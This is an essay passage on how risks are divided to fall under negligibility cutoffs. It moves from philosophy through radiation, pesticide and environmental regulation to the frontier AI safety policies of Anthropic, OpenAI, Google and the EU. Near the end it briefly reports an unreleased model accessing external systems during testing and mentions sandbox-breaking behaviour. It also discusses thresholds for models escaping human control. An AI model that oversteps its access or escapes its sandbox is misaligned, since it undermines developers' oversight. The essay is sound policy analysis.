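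Their second objection is that the theory lets people ignore dangers they could easily prevent. Diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are all abnormal conditions with effective treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A disease may be an abnormal state of the body, but once a patient has its symptoms, her not having it would need more explanation than her having it. Early Lyme disease may have no symptoms, so he considers someone booking a trip abroad who has no rash, fever or known tick bite. Smith thinks this person is entitled to ignore the possibility of Lyme disease, but that finding a tick bite could change this.

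That seems right about booking a trip, but the example is favourable to the theory. Suppose instead that the person is deciding whether to spend a few cents on a reliable test while the disease is still easy to cure. The evidence is the same, so they may still ignore the disease and save the money. The objection was about cheap precautions, and even after Smith's reply, the theory permits people to skip them whenever they have no particular reason for suspicion.

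Lundgren and Stefánsson's third objection is that the worst possibilities are often the most abnormal. Building materials sometimes release radon, a radioactive gas, usually in minute amounts. Very high levels would be more dangerous and also more unusual, so the theory seems to let us ignore the levels we should worry about most. Smith answers that knowing the average level doesn't make a high level abnormal in his sense, because a statistic alone doesn't mean that an exception needs a special explanation. If someone had thoroughly tested the materials and found them safe, a high level would need explaining, and we might then be entitled to ignore that possibility.

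Smith accepts the general point that his theory can let people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks it should. Suppose you are choosing between two grocery shops, and the road to one passes some diplomatic buildings. On that road you are slightly more likely to crash into an envoy on the way to urgent negotiations and so cause a nuclear war. In an expected-value calculation, this possibility could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive. Anyone who finds that absurd agrees with Smith that severity isn't always enough to make an outcome count. Lundgren and Stefánsson would need another way to exclude the possibility, or would have to let it affect the choice of shop.

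### A million abnormal failures

The rule that prevents division also prevents small risks from adding up, which is an advantage for some purposes. For an absolutist who drives every day, killing someone on one of her 18,000 trips is only as abnormal as doing so on the trip where a death would be least abnormal. If she may ignore each trip's risk, she may ignore the risk of them all, without having to say which trips form a series.

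But Smith himself points out that the total sometimes shouldn't be ignored. In his example, an earthquake has damaged a building, and 20 supports now hold up its roof. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal, but if one fails, the roof falls. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse would be about 64%. Yet the collapse is only as abnormal as the failure of the least reliable support. Smith asks whether someone thinking of moving in could ignore it, and leaves the problem open.

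Parfit's reactors make the problem worse. If the engineers have tested every component so well that any failure would call for a special explanation, the theory may let them ignore the possibility that some component will fail within 30 days, which has a probability of 95%. The theory is also wrong about what needs explaining. Over a year, either some component fails or none does, so one of those possibilities must have rank 0. Every failure has a higher rank, so the possibility that no component fails must have rank 0. The theory therefore treats a year without a failure as normal, although its probability is about 1 in 7 quadrillion. Any engineer who saw such a year would want to know what had happened, and would probably conclude that the estimated failure rate was wrong.

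A defender can say that Parfit's original engineers don't have this problem. They know only that each component has a one in a million chance of failing each day. On Smith's view of statistics, such a failure would be like drawing the marked ticket, so the engineers can't ignore the risk from even one component. This is a good answer to Parfit's case as he described it, but it makes testing look perverse. If two plants have the same failure rate and only one has tested its components, the engineers at the tested plant may ignore a nearly certain catastrophe, while those at the other may not.

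Smith suggests making the cutoff stricter when a lot is at stake. In the earlier paper, he admits that this looks ad hoc unless there is an independent reason to be strict in cases like the roof. High stakes alone can't be that reason, because then the stranger who threatens a nuclear war could make his threat count by making it worse. Smith also replies that the theory only permits people to ignore the collapse and doesn't require them to. But permission to ignore a 95% chance of catastrophe is still troubling, and Smith concedes that the possibility of a highly probable risk being negligible "remains troubling".

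Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson raise a related objection to the normic theory of risk, which underlies this cutoff. They argue that risks add up and that the theory doesn't allow for this. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting the theory, especially what it counts as maximal risk, can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

Another option is to ignore an outcome only if it is both abnormal and improbable. Smith rejects this because a chooser could divide the roof's collapse into outcomes so specific that each is improbable, which would make the second condition useless. His argument works against a test applied to each outcome separately. A chooser could instead add up the probability of everything she proposes to ignore as abnormal, and ignore none of it if the total is too high. Dividing the collapse more finely wouldn't change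 that total, so she couldn't ignore the 64% chance that the roof will fall.

This combined test would still forbid ignoring the lottery or the risk of running all the reactors for a month. But it brings back the question of how to count risks, which Smith's rule had made unnecessary. An engineer who decides about one component for one day is ignoring a probability of only one in a million, and the absolutist driver again needs to know whether the limit applies to one trip or to 50 years of trips.

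## How do safety regulators prevent hazards from being divided?

Like engineers and drivers who use a cutoff, regulators have to decide which risks to add together, and they face this problem with every power plant and chemical. They mostly solve it by convention. Rule writers choose a person, a source of risk and a period, and officials compare the resulting probability with the cutoff.

The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* (1986) explains why agencies wanted cutoffs. Chemists had learned to detect contaminants at parts per trillion, and carcinogens had been found to be common in ordinary food, so there were more substances than agencies could study. A later section of the same chapter, the National Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (1986), adds a political reason. Some laws demand protection whatever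 it costs, and a cutoff lets officials ignore trivial risks under those laws without openly trading safety for money.

### One in a million of what?

The best-known American cutoff is a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer. Adler's survey in *Why De Minimis?* includes these uses of it and similar cutoffs, as they stood in 2007:

| Decision | Cutoff | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to consider stricter limits on a carcinogenic air pollutant | 1 in a million over a lifetime | The most exposed person |
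| Whether to clean up an inactive waste site | 1 in a million over a lifetime | Someone with the highest exposure officials can reasonably expect |
| Whether to license certain carcinogenic food additives | 1 in a million over a lifetime | Someone who eats more of it than 90% of consumers |
| Whether to regulate a workplace carcinogen | Well below 1 in 1,000 over a lifetime | Someone exposed for a whole working life |
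| Whether a nuclear reactor meets a safety goal | 1 in 2 million a year, for prompt death in an accident | An average person living nearby |

In most of these cases, officials look only at the risk that one source adds. According to the National Academies chapter, it would be little comfort to learn that no chemical in your drinking water has more than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of giving you cancer if there are hundreds of such chemicals. If there were 300, each just under that figure, the combined risk over 70 years would be about 1 in 500.

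Agencies disagree about which sources to combine. James Taylor, the senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared its approach with that of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Completion of Response to the Staff Requirements Memorandum, for SECY-95-249* (1996). He reported that the EPA typically applied its limits to each contaminant separately under the laws on air and drinking water, but to all contaminants together at hazardous waste sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied its limit to each licensed facility or activity separately, so in principle someone living near two facilities could receive twice the permitted dose.

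The drinking water standards had separate limits for three groups of radioactive substances. By Taylor's figures, someone who drank water at the most dangerous end of all three limits for life would have had about a 1 in 460 chance of fatal cancer from it, although the EPA generally aimed for a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Taylor thought it unlikely that anyone's water would contain all three groups at their limits.

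A common defence of treating sources separately is that one contaminant often accounts for most of the risk, as benzene may in the air around an oil refinery. The National Academies chapter similarly argues that if a substance reaches people through food, air and water, the total is unlikely to be more than several times the largest of the three. But this is reassuring only about risks that nobody has divided on purpose. Someone trying to get under a cutoff would make the pieces equal, so the largest would be a poor guide to the total.

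An agency can also allow for accumulation by lowering the cutoff. According to the National Academies chapter, the Food and Drug Administration used stricter cutoffs for food additives than other bodies proposed for radiation, because there are far more additives than sources of radiation.

Engineers who plan for natural disasters have to choose a period as well. The "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and the US Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to withstand it and nothing larger. Over 70 years, a town behind such a levee has about a 51% chance of a larger flood. Building codes often use the 475-year earthquake, which has a 10% chance of happening over 50 years. Fifty years is closer than one year to the time people will spend in the building, so the 50-year figure gives a better idea of the risk they face.

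### Adding up pesticides

US pesticide law has the clearest rules for combining exposures. Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues (1998), in *The Food Quality Protection Act*, describe how Congress changed the standard for pesticide residues in 1996. Previously, a zero-risk standard applied to carcinogenic food additives, including some residues. Dividing a risk could not get around that standard, because even the smallest risk was prohibited. The new standard allows a residue if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure", so Congress had to specify which exposures to combine.

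The Act requires regulators to combine exposures in two ways. They must consider all the ways people encounter a pesticide, including food, drinking water and use around the home. They must also consider the combined effects of different pesticides that harm the body in the same way, which the Act calls a common mechanism of toxicity. Suppose a person can safely absorb at most 10 units of a pesticide per day, and a child gets 4 units from fruit, 4 from water and 4 from the lawn. Each source would pass by itself, but the total is 12 units, so the pesticide fails. Replacing half of the pesticide with a related chemical that is equally toxic and works in the same way would not help the manufacturer, because regulators would count both.

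These requirements are still law. The U.S. Code, as published in January 2026, specifically requires regulators to consider the cumulative effects on infants and children. The EPA's *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* covers pesticides with a common mechanism.

The common mechanism rule uses a scientific test to decide which chemicals count as a single risk. If two chemicals block the same enzyme, a harmless dose of each may add up to a harmful dose. But the risks from pesticides that cause harm in different ways can also add up, because each pesticide increases a person's overall chance of becoming ill. Someone exposed to 50 pesticides with 50 different mechanisms could face a substantial total risk that this part of the law doesn't require regulators to calculate.

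### Rotating the workers

Dividing a risk among people can satisfy a limit without preventing any harm. Suppose a reactor repair involves a total radiation dose of 40 rem. The US limit for a radiation worker is 5 rem per year, so nobody may do the whole job, but the manager can rotate enough workers through it to keep each under the limit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Below Regulatory Concern; Policy Statement* (1990) estimates 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem, assuming that risk is proportional to dose at all levels. On that assumption, the options compare as follows:

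| Workers | Dose to each | Each worker's risk of fatal cancer | Expected fatal cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 rem | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 5 rem | 1 in 400 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.2 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |

With slightly more than 200 workers, each worker's risk would fall below Buffon's cutoff, but the expected number of deaths would be the same. That number might be higher in practice, because every extra worker receives some radiation on the way in and out, and people new to a job may take longer to do it.

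Rotation doesn't reduce the expected number of cancers, but it prevents injuries that occur only at high doses. It also spares one person a 1 in 50 risk of death, which matters a lot on theories that consider each individual's objection.

Regulators respond by measuring collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, which here is 40 person-rem in every row. Rotating workers doesn't reduce it, so a manager who has to lower it must shield the source, shorten the job or wait for the radioactivity to decay. In radiation protection, people are supposed to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when every worker is already under the limit. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, the International Commission on Radiological Protection once argued that higher estimates of radiation's danger needn't be a major consideration in setting dose limits, because limits shouldn't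 be the main means of control if people follow this principle. The international commission modified that position in 1990.

### "Below regulatory concern"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 policy combined a cutoff on individual risk with a cutoff on collective dose. It was meant to guide decisions to exempt small amounts of radioactive material from some or all controls, such as the material in smoke detectors, slightly contaminated land and very low-level waste. The Commission would consider each "practice", meaning an activity or a set of similar, coordinated activities with one purpose. It could exempt a practice without further analysis of costs and risks if the practice met two criteria:

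- The average dose in the most exposed group was below 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem for consumer products and other widely distributed items. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem.
- The collective dose was below 1,000 person-rem a year.

The Commission chose the individual figure much as Buffon chose his. People don't seem to mind receiving 60 to 70 millirem more per year in Denver than in Washington, or about 5 millirem on a return flight across the country, so the Commission reasoned that 10 millirem a year was acceptable. Receiving that dose every year for 70 years would carry about a 1 in 2,900 risk of fatal cancer.

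The Commission expected people to try to divide their risks. It promised to define practices broadly so that it would not evaluate their effects "in a piecemeal fashion". It also said it would not allow anyone to dilute or split up radioactive material to escape controls. It expected these precautions to keep anyone's total dose from licensed and exempted sources below 100 millirem a year.

Commissioner James Curtiss objected that the collective limit was too high. If the Commission exempted about fifteen practices near the limit, which he thought was reasonable to expect, they would cause between 5 and 10 cancers or other health effects each year, even if nobody had divided a practice to qualify. He proposed a limit of 100 person-rem, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had recommended.

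The policy also allowed individual doses below 0.1 millirem a year to be left out of the collective total. This brought back the division of risk that collective dose was supposed to prevent. If a product gave 0.09 millirem a year to each of 230 million people, roughly the US population in the early 1980s, the collective dose would be 20,700 person-rem, about twenty times the limit. By the Commission's estimate, that would cause about ten fatal cancers a year. But the official total would be zero, because each person's dose is small enough to leave out.

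The Commission thought that including such small doses would suggest more certainty than the science supports. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the figure of ten deaths, but not to replace it with zero. A National Academy of Sciences committee that the Commission cited had written that, at these levels, the true risk per unit of dose could be higher or lower than the estimate.

Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, criticised the policy in *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*, and the public was also concerned. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Withdraws Below Regulatory Concern Policy Statements* (1993) reports that the Commission suspended the policy in July 1991, Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the Commission formally withdrew it in August 1993. The Commission kept its power to grant exemptions and said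 it would consider requests individually under its older criteria. In 1990, it had warned that deciding case by case would not ensure consistent control of the risks from exempted practices.

### Projects cut into sections

Environmental reviews have a similar problem, although the cutoff is usually the size of a project's effects rather than a probability. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must prepare a detailed statement on major actions that significantly affect the environment. An agency could avoid this work by dividing a highway into short sections and finding that none had significant effects. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by calling an action temporary or breaking it into small parts.

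That regulation no longer exists. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed all versions of the regulations from 11 April 2025, after President Trump rescinded the executive order that the Council had cited as its authority to issue them. The Council finalised the removal, without changes, on 8 January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury describes the result as a decentralised system in which each agency's own procedures are the main rules. The Department of the Interior (2026), for example, finalised its revised procedures in February.

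The Council has also proposed a template for these procedures. In it, the Council urges each agency to set a dollar amount below which the agency would presume that an action isn't "major" and so needs no review, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025). Because budgets are easy to divide and the government-wide rule against dividing projects is gone, an agency that adopts this new cutoff will need its own rule.

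The courts have also narrowed what agencies must consider together. *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) discusses the end of the regulations alongside the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County*, which concerned a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway didn't have to assess the effects of the drilling and refining it might encourage, because those were separate projects.

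The European Union's Court of Justice has taken a stricter approach to splitting. EU law requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects, but lets member states set size thresholds for some kinds of project. In 1999, the Court ruled against Ireland because its thresholds ignored the cumulative effect of small projects, such as peat extraction. All the projects of a certain kind could then escape assessment even if their combined effects were significant. In 2004, it ruled against Spain for failing to assess a 13-kilometre section of a much longer railway line. Spain argued that the section wasn't a long-distance railway, but the Court replied that any long line could avoid assessment if authorities could consider it in short sections.

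The Irish case didn't depend on anyone having deliberately split a project. A rule that forbids only deliberate splitting would not have protected the bogs if hundreds of unrelated people had each extracted a little peat.

### Cutoffs that save effort

Adler thinks the only promising defence of regulators' cutoffs is that officials have limited time and ability to process information. An ideally rational official who wanted to promote welfare would calculate each policy's expected value over every possible history of the world, and would need no cutoff.

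No real official can do this, since nobody can hold even one complete history of the world in mind. Officials have to simplify, and a cutoff is one way to do so. They can leave out unlikely scientific models or use a quick estimate of individual risk to decide which hazards deserve a full study. Screening hazards with quick estimates saves effort if the estimates take less work than the full studies they replace.

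A cutoff isn't good just because it saves effort, since flipping a coin would save even more. Adler argues that we have no workable method for finding the best compromise between effort and accuracy, because officials would have to do the full analysis to know how often the cutoff led to the wrong decision, and then they would no longer need the cutoff. He also warns that a cutoff can badly distort a decision if the ignored outcomes have a substantial combined probability and are much better or worse than the rest.

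He also considers the defence that a clear numerical rule might constrain officials who may be lazy or too friendly to industry. He doubts this, because checking whether an agency has estimated a tiny probability correctly is much harder than checking whether a car is going 55 miles an hour.

If cutoffs exist to save effort, it matters a great deal whether people can choose the size of the risks they submit. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 products to assess, each used by 100,000 people. A quick estimate costs $1,000 and a full study costs $100,000. The agency fully studies only products that add more than a 1 in a million risk of death per user, which leaves out 900 of them. If the risk from those 900 averages a tenth of the cutoff, they will cause about nine deaths. The agency saves about $89 million. Studying those products would have been worth at most $54 million, even if it prevented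 all nine deaths, at $6 million per life, the figure Adler uses in an example.

Suppose a firm has a product with a 50 in a million risk, which would kill about five people, and sells it as 51 separate items that the same customers use together. Each item's risk is just under the cutoff, so the agency studies none of them and misses five deaths that a single $100,000 study could have revealed. The cutoff was worth using because most of the risks below it were far below it, and the firm undermines this by aiming just under it. According to the National Academies chapter, a cutoff could give industry a target for avoiding regulation.

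A cutoff that saves effort needs a rule against deliberate division. Such a rule is easier to justify than the rules philosophers have looked for, because officials don't need to discover the one correct way to count risks. They only need to ask whether the 51 items would have been one product without the cutoff, which is usually easy to determine.

A ban on deliberate division doesn't cover risks that accumulate by accident, like those from Curtiss's fifteen practices. Regulators can address these by combining all exposures, as in pesticide law, but that takes more work. If they had to combine everything, as Lundgren and Stefánsson's global application requires, they would lose the savings in work that justified the cutoff. It takes less work to keep a list of exemptions and check their total risk from time to time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission intended to review its exemptions periodically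 under its 1990 policy. Such a review can catch accumulated risks that regulators missed when they granted exemptions one by one, though it may come too late if the harm is irreversible.

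## What do AI safety rules count as one risk?

AI developers also have to decide which risks to add together, and they have fewer conventions to follow than regulators of pesticides or radiation. A company may release many models in a year, each a little more capable than the last, and use others only internally. It can assess the risk of one model, one training run, one way of deploying a model, or everything it does. It can also assess how much it adds to the whole industry's risk.

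Several companies have written rules for severe risks, such as an AI helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit METR, says that companies typically test their models during training and before and after deployment. The rules differ in what they treat as one thing to assess and what they compare it with.

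The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood before an update in April 2026, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI.

| Rules | What they assess as one | When a fresh assessment is due | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | All released models and the riskiest internal ones, on one date | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a new model is significantly more capable | Every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public |
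| OpenAI, April 2025 version | One model or agent, as deployed | At each frontier release, after a significant change in deployment, or when an update brings unexpectedly large gains | Fixed High and Critical capability levels |
| Google, version 3.0 (September 2025) | One model and its later versions | At the first outside release, then when a version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Earlier versions, then fixed Critical Capability Levels |
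| EU Code of Practice and guidelines | One model, including its developer's later work on it | At least every 6 months for the most capable models, and when further training or new uses raise the risk | The last report on the same model |

Rules that compare each model with the previous release are the most vulnerable to small steps. A company that has to reassess only when a model is much more capable than the one before may never have to if it releases models often.

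### One report on many models

Anthropic's rules cover the most at once. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its "models and actions" as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. The report includes every model the company has released, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment (acting on goals its developers didn't intend) or from automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards for each kind of catastrophe, and then the overall risk.

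This resembles whole-policy evaluation, but each report covers a single date. Ten consecutive reports could each describe a low risk without anyone calculating the total risk over the years they span.

Between reports, Anthropic must analyse a new public model separately only if it is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. This is better than a comparison with the previous release, because unanalysed models don't become part of the comparison. If five small updates go unanalysed, the company must still compare the sixth with the last model it analysed. The rule is weaker if a few paragraphs in a system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, count as an analysis, because a company could then reset the comparison by writing them for every release.

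The comparison point used to be harder to move. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Splitting a large capability gain across several releases would not have avoided a report, because each model would still be compared with Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, compared new public models with those in the company's most recent Risk Report, so the comparison point moved every few months. Under version 3.4, it can move with each release.

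The policy also doesn't put a number on "significantly", so an outsider who suspects that a company has split one large advance into several insignificant ones has no figure to check against. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's "fundamental design principle is flexibility".

### When computing power set the schedule

Earlier rules did set numerical intervals for testing. In 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft framework that year used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, used a sixfold one.

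Suppose each of four updates multiplies a model's effective compute by 1.5. Together they multiply it by about 5, so a company using the fourfold rule would have to test the model by the fourth update if it measures growth from the last model it tested. If it measures from the last release, updates of this size would never require a test.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to include a safety margin, showing that a model would stay below a dangerous level even if effective compute grew sixfold. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this margin, and that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. Part of the case for replacing the numerical triggers was therefore that companies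 couldn't use them well. But judgements about what is significant are also hard to make well, and they are much harder for anyone else to check.

### Can a fixed level stay fixed?

A rule that sets a fixed level of capability is less affected by dividing progress into small steps. If the level is the ability to help an amateur make a known weapon, a model that can do this has reached it, however small the last improvement was. Dividing the progress into twenty releases only changes which release reaches the level.

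If Google reassesses a model only when a version performs materially better than the previous one, a series of small updates could bring the model close to a critical level without triggering a reassessment. Under the same rule, Google would detect the cumulative improvement if it compared each version with the last one it had fully assessed.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and merged the risk domains of misalignment and automated machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Merging the domains helps with the counting problem, because two risks that each look acceptable alone may not be acceptable together.

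Companies can also change the thresholds themselves. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for AI systems that could copy themselves and survive without human help to a checkpoint, because it no longer thought those abilities called for stricter safeguards. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to that threshold and to the one for automated AI research. The revisions may be right, since the early thresholds were partly guesses. But a company has the most reason to revise a threshold when its models are close to it, which is also when a revision matters most.

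Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how the baseline for a comparison can change. In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Version 3.4 distinguishes AI's contribution to research and engineering from other causes of faster progress, such as more staff or computing power. But on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated this risk as low, partly because the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". If AI speeds up research more each year, a model can match the trend however much it accelerates research.

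*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that by November, METR had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic had told investors it might soon reach a sharp acceleration, but that it had not yet judged that any model crossed the threshold. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), citing the Financial Times, then reported that the company had activated part of its policy.

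### When does a modified model become a new one?

The EU has gone furthest in defining what counts as a single model. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under them, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after the main training run, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by presenting a series of updates as separate small models.

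Two models from separate training runs count as two, even if they share a flaw and one company sells both to the same customers.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone else who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This cutoff stands in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

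People can divide computing power as easily as probability. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the one-third threshold is 10²⁵. Four companies then modify the model in turn, each using 0.9 × 10²⁵. Together they use 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than the original developer did, but if the test applies to each modification separately, none of them becomes responsible for the result. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, since a little fine-tuning may remove a model's refusals.

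Most modifiers who cross the line have to document only what they changed. But someone who crosses it by modifying a model with systemic risk must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For these models, one more percentage point of computing power can therefore bring the full set of duties.

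The Code of Practice, which companies sign to show that they comply with the Act, governs what happens within a model's life. Companies must update their report on a model when they have reason to think the report no longer justifies accepting the model's risks. OpenAI has adopted this requirement, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. In principle, this handles small changes well, because the company must judge whether the whole model is still acceptable rather than whether the latest change was.

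### Is the risk in the release or in the training?

A rule that requires a model to be assessed at public release treats release as the point where the danger starts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, applies to the company's externally deployed models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models evading human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, it said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond the law.

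That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the company responded by rewriting its safety rules and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a similar complaint about Anthropic from the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that the company's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding rules on internal deployment.

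In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for each training run would cover dangers that arise before release. But sound safety cases for twenty separate runs would not show that the runs were acceptably safe together, unless each developer also had to count the risks of its other runs.

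Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed a law with a similar starting point. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. Anthropic delayed its own next training run from November to January while it strengthened its safeguards. It is also assessing significant advances in algorithms before using them in training. An algorithmic advance is a still smaller unit than a model, but it is useful to assess because many later models may share it.

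Risk also depends on how a model is deployed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released as two products in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.2. Other Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If it were wrong, weaker filters would have increased the risk, and comparing Fable 5.2's capabilities with its predecessor's would not reveal the increase.

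### What would rivals have released anyway?

Companies increasingly use marginal-risk reasoning, which asks how much risk they add to what other companies already impose. Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its policy in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that society should care about the risk from the industry as a whole. It says that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could do less safety research.

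Anthropic therefore publishes recommendations for the whole industry and keeps a separate list of things it will do regardless of others. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how this comparison affected its decision, the benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument about its small share plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

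Competitors also affect whether Anthropic will delay a model. Under version 3.0, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, it will match them or delay. Most real situations probably fall between these two cases, with a few competitors close behind and some of them careless.

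The argument for marginal reasoning is strong for a single decision. A company that withholds a model when an equally dangerous one is already on sale prevents little harm and may give up a chance to make things better. Expected value also depends on the difference between releasing and not releasing, so someone who rejects all cutoffs should still care about marginal risk.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose two companies each sell a model that is enough to help an amateur make a weapon. If one company withdrew its model, the amateur would use the other, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero. Yet together the companies have created the whole danger, like two people who shoot the same victim when either bullet would have killed him. This result doesn't depend on a negligibility cutoff, because the difference each company makes really is tiny.

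The comparison point also moves with each release. Suppose five companies take turns releasing models, each slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one so far. Each company compares its model with a world that already contains the last release, and correctly reports that its model adds little risk. After four rounds, there have been twenty small increases, and the total risk may be far higher than anyone would have accepted at the start. Comparing each release with the models available on some fixed date would show the total increase, but that comparison would gradually stop describing the choice a company faces.

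Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether those risks are unavoidable depends on who is acting. One company can't prevent its rivals' releases, but the companies could prevent them together, or a government could. A release may also cause some of the risk it is compared with, if a rival responds by releasing its own model sooner. If a company counted this effect, its marginal risk would sometimes be larger than the risk from its model alone.

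OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a narrower clause. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies with this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but both could still lower their requirements towards those of a third company that takes no care. The last condition is in effect a negligibility cutoff on each adjustment, so several adjustments that each add no meaningful risk could together add a meaningful one.

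Anthropic's policy has one defence against this drift, a requirement that the company say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. Readers can then see the total risk, which marginal reasoning leaves out. But the requirement doesn't limit how high that total may go.

### From "very low" to "low"

An AI risk rating depends on which harms it covers. Anthropic rated alignment risk as "very low" in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5. This category covers catastrophic harm from a model's own misaligned behaviour, including when Anthropic's staff use the model. Anthropic separately judges the danger of people using its models to make weapons and the danger from automated AI research, so neither rating describes the total risk from either model.

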